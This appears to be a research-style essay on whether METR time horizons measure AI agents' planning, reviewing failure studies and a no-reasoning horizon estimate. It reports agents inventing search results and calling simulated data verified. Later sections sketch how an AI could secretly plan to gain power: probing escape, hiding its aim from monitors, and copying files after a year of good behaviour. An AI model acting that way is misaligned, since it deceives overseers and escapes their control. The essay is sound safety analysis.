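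An agent may also complete a long task by following a routine it has already learned instead of making a new plan. A developer who has set up dozens of web servers can do this, and a model that has read thousands of guides to the same job might too. If long tasks are rarer than short ones in training data, horizons could grow partly because companies train their models on more examples of long tasks.

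Wang and colleagues provide some of the better evidence that dependent decisions require planning. They built sets of tasks that became steadily longer and collected more than 3,100 runs by versions of GPT-5 and Claude. The tasks involved using websites, operating systems and databases, and controlling simulated robots. As the tasks got longer, planning errors and memory failures, such as forgetting a constraint, became the main reasons the agents failed.

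For the operating system and database tasks, the researchers added length by inserting necessary steps, much as a METR task gets longer when it has more dependent parts. For the web and robot tasks, they mostly joined separate tasks, which METR wouldn't count as one longer task unless the parts affected each other. An AI model labeled the causes of failure. Human experts checked its labels on 40 runs and agreed with it more closely than they agreed with one another.

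### What agents get wrong

If agents with longer horizons plan better, they should make fewer planning mistakes. Kwa and colleagues provide a small test. They took random samples of failed runs by a November 2023 version of GPT-4 and by o1, whose horizon was about four and a half times as long, and gave each run one label.

The first two columns of figures in the table are their counts. The last two are rough estimates of how often each kind of failure occurs, based on the models' average success rates on HCAST of 30% and 54%.

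| Main cause of failure | GPT-4, runs | o1, runs | GPT-4, per 100 attempts | o1, per 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor planning or choice of tools | 4 | 6 | 9 | 9 |
| Wrong mental arithmetic or reasoning | 6 | 7 | 14 | 10 |
| Abandoning the task early | 8 | 16 | 18 | 23 |
| Repeating failed actions | 12 | 2 | 27 | 3 |
| Other | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Total | 31 | 32 | 70 | 46 |

A run counted as poor planning if the agent's overall plan could not have worked or its tools could not have done the job. On these estimates, poor planning was as common with o1 as with GPT-4. Nearly all the improvement came from agents repeating failed commands less often.

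That drop is still relevant to planning. In one run, GPT-4 Turbo put a backslash in the wrong place in a Python file, tried many times to repair it and gave up. A later model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, also made several bad edits to a file, but then rewrote the whole file. Changing approach when the current one isn't working is part of using a model of the world to carry out a plan, though a fairly basic part.

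Four runs and six are too few to show much. o1 failed on harder tasks, where it is more difficult to make a workable plan, and an agent that gets stuck repeating a command may never get far enough for a bad plan to matter. METR's software also prompted o1 to write plans. Early abandonment is hard to classify because many of those runs ended when the agent submitted an answer before looking at all the information it needed, which could be a failure of planning or of persistence.

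The labels also cover only failures. To learn whether agents succeed by planning, researchers would have to examine successful runs and check whether later actions followed from earlier predictions.

### Carrying out a plan that someone else made

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested how models perform when they don't have to plan. Their paper, *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, defines planning as deciding what steps to take and in what order, and execution as carrying them out. The researchers gave each model a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with numbers from −99 to 99. On each turn they supplied a word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total. Since they supplied both the plan (the words) and the knowledge (the dictionary), the models could go wrong only in execution.

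All but the smallest models got the first step right almost every time, but they soon made mistakes. When they had to answer without reasoning first, even the best model in this experiment, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake. Mistakes also led to more mistakes. When the researchers planted wrong totals in the record of earlier turns, the models became less accurate on later ones. This happened to larger models too, but not to Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering.

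In a separate test, the researchers gave each model many words at once and measured the longest list it could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. The limit was 2,176 words for GPT-5, 432 for Claude Sonnet 4, and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT-5's limit was about 18 times Gemini's, even though the task required no planning.

The same could happen with time horizons. If an agent gets each step right with probability p, and any mistake is fatal, the number of steps at which it succeeds half the time is

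H = ln 0.5 / ln p

Raising p from 99% to 99.9% raises H from 69 steps to 693. If each step takes a person a minute, the horizon rises from a little over an hour to eleven and a half hours, which is about the difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.6 on METR's tasks. A fall in careless errors from one step in a hundred to one in a thousand could produce the whole gain without any improvement in planning.

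This calculation shows only what could have happened. It assumes a constant error rate and no correction of mistakes, but a constant failure rate fits METR's recent data poorly. METR's agents can also write a program to add up numbers, which avoids the slips that Sinha and colleagues measured. They describe progress on their test as necessary but not sufficient for carrying out long tasks in the real world, where there may be several good plans and the difficulty of each action depends on the plan.

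METR could run a similar experiment on its own suite by having experts write a plan for each long task and measuring agents' horizons with and without the plans. If the plans made little difference, something other than planning would be limiting the agents. If they made a large difference that shrank from one generation of models to the next, that would be much better evidence of improved planning than a longer horizon alone.

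### Where long runs go wrong

Execution slips can't explain all failures, because many long runs go wrong when the agent makes a choice. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* traced 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems back to the first error that led to each failure. The median error occurred 18% of the way through the run. In 40 runs, this first error was a wrong decision by an agent that had adequate information, and in 25 an agent made something up, such as the result of a search it had not done.

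The agents rarely recovered from their errors. In 68 runs, evidence contradicting the error appeared before the run failed, but agents acted on it in only seven. One agent noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified. Even when agents changed course, they typically changed their next action but kept the underlying false belief. In 56 runs, the fault lay in the plan, the task brief or the rule for when to stop, so returning the agents to an earlier point would only have led them to repeat it.

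These results are evidence both for and against the agents meeting Carlsmith's condition. Many of them acted on a plan for a long time, and the condition doesn't require plans to succeed. But they were bad at updating their models of the world, which would make their planning much less dangerous to people who react to what they do.

An AI model labelled all 95 runs, and no human check of its labels is available yet. For 88 of the runs, its labels could be compared with human labels of the step that decided the failure. The model's label was within one step of the human label in 59% of these runs, though the model and the human labellers were answering slightly different questions. The tasks were mainly question answering, with some programming.

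A larger study, *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026), found a similar pattern in single coding agents. It examined 1,184 failed runs by seven models on 89 command-line tasks. An AI model drafted the labels, and two people reviewed each run and decided the final labels. In half of the runs, the agent had made the decisive error by step 7. Half were past recovery by about step 12, though the first visible sign of trouble typically appeared only around step 16. Most of the errors concerned what the agent knew or how it interpreted evidence.

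Runs in this dataset, including successful ones, averaged about 35 steps, so the decisive error came roughly a fifth of the way through a typical run. The agents succeeded in 34% of all runs. If fatal errors occurred at a constant rate on equally hard tasks, half of them would come in the first 37% of a failed run. The decisive errors came earlier than that, which hints that agents are more likely to make a fatal error in their opening choices than in routine later steps. But some tasks were probably much harder than others, and fatal errors would come early anyway on tasks that agents nearly always fail.

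If early choices determine the outcome of many runs, an agent probably has to get better at them to complete longer tasks. Making such choices also seems closer to planning than adding up numbers is. However, most of the models in the study date from 2025, and neither study measured whether models with longer horizons made fewer early errors.

### Planning without written reasoning

All these labels come from records of what agents wrote and did, so they can miss planning that a model does internally. Researchers can estimate how much a model can do internally by making it answer immediately, without written reasoning, and calculating a time horizon from its answers.

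A test of GPT-6 Astra on 37 benchmarks put its 50% horizon without written reasoning at between eight minutes and an hour, and probably between 15 and 40 minutes. The earlier GPT-5.5 had a horizon of about three minutes.

The Astra figure depends partly on an assumption. The model scored at least 98% on ten of the benchmarks, so those could not show where it starts to fail. Fitting the usual curve to the 31 benchmarks with short answers gave a horizon of two and a half hours, with very wide uncertainty. The researchers then added ten imaginary benchmarks whose problems would take people 2 to 96 hours and assumed that Astra would score zero on all of them, which lowered the estimate to 19 minutes. A critic replied that Astra might well solve some two-hour problems in this way, and that the results supported only a lower limit of about eight minutes. The critic also doubted that a single horizon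 makes sense for a model whose success depends so little on task length.

Results on individual benchmarks suggest that the combined figure is a poor guide to planning. Astra's horizon was about 17 seconds on the Tower of London, a puzzle psychologists use to test planning, in which the player rearranges coloured balls on pegs in a few moves. Its horizon was between one and a half and two and a half hours, depending on the calculation method, on a test of spotting sabotage in a record of another agent's actions. Reading a long record takes a person a long time, but a model can process it all at once, so it can have a long horizon on that test without looking far ahead.

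Astra solved 70% of the Tower of London puzzles without writing anything down, compared with 37% for GPT-5.5. Its ability to look ahead internally is limited but improving.

Astra has a horizon of about 40 hours on METR's tasks, where it can write out its reasoning. This is more than a hundred times the 19-minute estimate. The two sets of tasks are very different, but a gap this large suggests that agents depend on written reasoning for most of the planning in long tasks. Written reasoning should therefore contain much of the evidence about how they plan, unless a model deliberately leaves out part of its plan.

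A harmful plan can be short, however. A person needs only a few minutes to wonder whether escape is possible and think of an innocent-looking way to find out. An agent on a long task could have many opportunities to do the same. A 19-minute horizon doesn't establish that Astra can plan this way, since solving a maths problem quickly is different from forming a secret aim and keeping to it from one step to the next.

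### From benchmark tasks to gaining power

Even an agent that plans well on METR's tasks might not be able to plan to gain power. The two activities differ in several ways:

| | METR's original tasks | A plan to gain power over people |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | The instructions state it | The system has an aim of its own and has to work out that power would help |
| Feedback | Often quick, from tests or error messages | Often slow or ambiguous |
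| Opponents | No other autonomous agents, though five tasks ask for code that can withstand an adversary | People and monitoring systems that react |
| Delay | The task ends when the agent submits its work | The system may have to wait months for an opportunity |
| Retries | Few tasks punish a single mistake | A discovered attempt could lead people to shut the system down or retrain it |

One of Rein's colleagues would not call any of METR's tasks messy, partly because they tell the agent what to do. In the real world, Rein told AXRP, "a lot of the challenge is figuring out what the hell you should do". An agent that has never had to choose its own intermediate goals may be bad at it, and the weak results on METR's judgment tasks suggest that this is a real limitation.

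Human time also leaves out waiting. Suppose a system behaves well for a year, gains access to an important server and then spends 20 minutes copying files. If it spent the year doing only work it was asked to do, the copying is the only added labour, so the plan might count as a 20-minute task. Keeping to an aim for a year without revealing it is the hard part, and no test with a horizon of 40 or 200 hours measures that.

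Kwa and colleagues offer slight evidence about how models handle opponents. They noticed that newer models had improved greatly on tasks that involved defeating an opposing strategy or being aware of their own limitations. But an opponent in a test environment follows the strategy its designers gave it, while a security team that notices something odd can change its methods, ask for help or cut off access.

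METR's January note says that some tasks, where reliability is critical and checking is hard, are worth automating only at success rates of 98% or more. Secret attempts to gain power could also require high reliability, though some failures would look like ordinary mistakes, and a system running as thousands of copies might get many chances.

A plan to gain power could include breaking into a computer, setting up copies of a model on new machines or speeding up AI research. These steps are close to tasks that METR tests, and an agent with a long time horizon is more likely to be able to do them. The benchmark gives much less information about whether the agent could choose the right steps, put them in order and keep people from noticing.

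### Capability or planning?

Time horizons are more direct evidence about another of Carlsmith's properties, advanced capability, which means outperforming the best humans at tasks that bring power. An agent that completes more of METR's tasks is more capable in the fields they come from, whatever method it uses. Carlsmith's hypothetical program that recognised patterns and never planned could have a very long time horizon on hacking tasks.

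The match isn't exact, since METR compares agents with skilled newcomers to a project rather than the best people in the field. An agent that succeeds 50% of the time on a task that takes such a person a week doesn't necessarily outperform that person, let alone the best experts. Still, completing hacking tasks is direct evidence of being good at hacking, while the argument about planning needs all four steps.

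Kwa and colleagues attribute the growth in horizons mainly to greater reliability, better adaptation to mistakes, better logical reasoning and better use of tools. Adapting to mistakes is the closest of these to planning, and reasoning may contribute to it. Different models also tend to succeed on the same tasks, with an average correlation of about 0.73, which suggests that tasks are easy or hard for models in general. This fits the earlier results on maths and science questions, which suggested that horizons track a broad improvement.

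Measuring planning would require looking at how an agent works. *The Horizon Gap* distinguishes time horizon from coherence, which means that an agent's actions stay consistent with one evolving picture of its goal and plan. An incoherent agent drifts, forgets what it committed to or contradicts itself. METR could have reviewers score its recorded runs for coherence and compare models with similar horizons. If two agents have a horizon of ten hours but one abandons its plan twice as often, that difference would be evidence about planning that the horizon doesn't provide.

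### Errors in both directions

A long horizon can overstate an agent's planning ability, because an agent can complete long tasks without looking far ahead. It may improve its work by testing it repeatedly, follow a routine from its training, or make so few mistakes that it can finish a long series of simple steps. These abilities are all useful, and some could be dangerous.

An agent can also plan well and still have a short horizon. It may know what to do but fail because it clicks in the wrong place, as agents often did on the original OSWorld, or adds two numbers incorrectly. Better vision or a calculator could lengthen the agent's horizon without changing how it plans, and the improvement would surprise people who had judged its planning by its horizon.

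The same is true when an agent can retry. On METR's curve, GPT-5 has a 10% chance of completing a task that takes a person about 34 hours, which is roughly 15 times its 50% horizon. If it could make seven independent attempts and recognise a success, its chance of completing the task would rise to 52%. METR's repeated runs are far from independent, so the real gain would be smaller. Even so, an agent's horizon for a single attempt can be much shorter than the tasks it could complete by retrying.

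Splitting up the work can have an even larger effect. Suppose an agent has a one-hour horizon and faces a 40-hour project that divides into 40 one-hour parts. If it tries each part once, with a 50% chance of success, it will almost never complete the project. If it can check each part and retry until it succeeds, and the attempts are independent, it needs about 80 attempts on average. METR's rule excludes projects that split up easily from its long tasks, but real-world work can include them.

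Someone still has to divide the project sensibly and make sure the parts fit together. The agent may need very little ability to plan if a person does this, but if the agent does it, a one-hour horizon seriously understates how far ahead it can plan.
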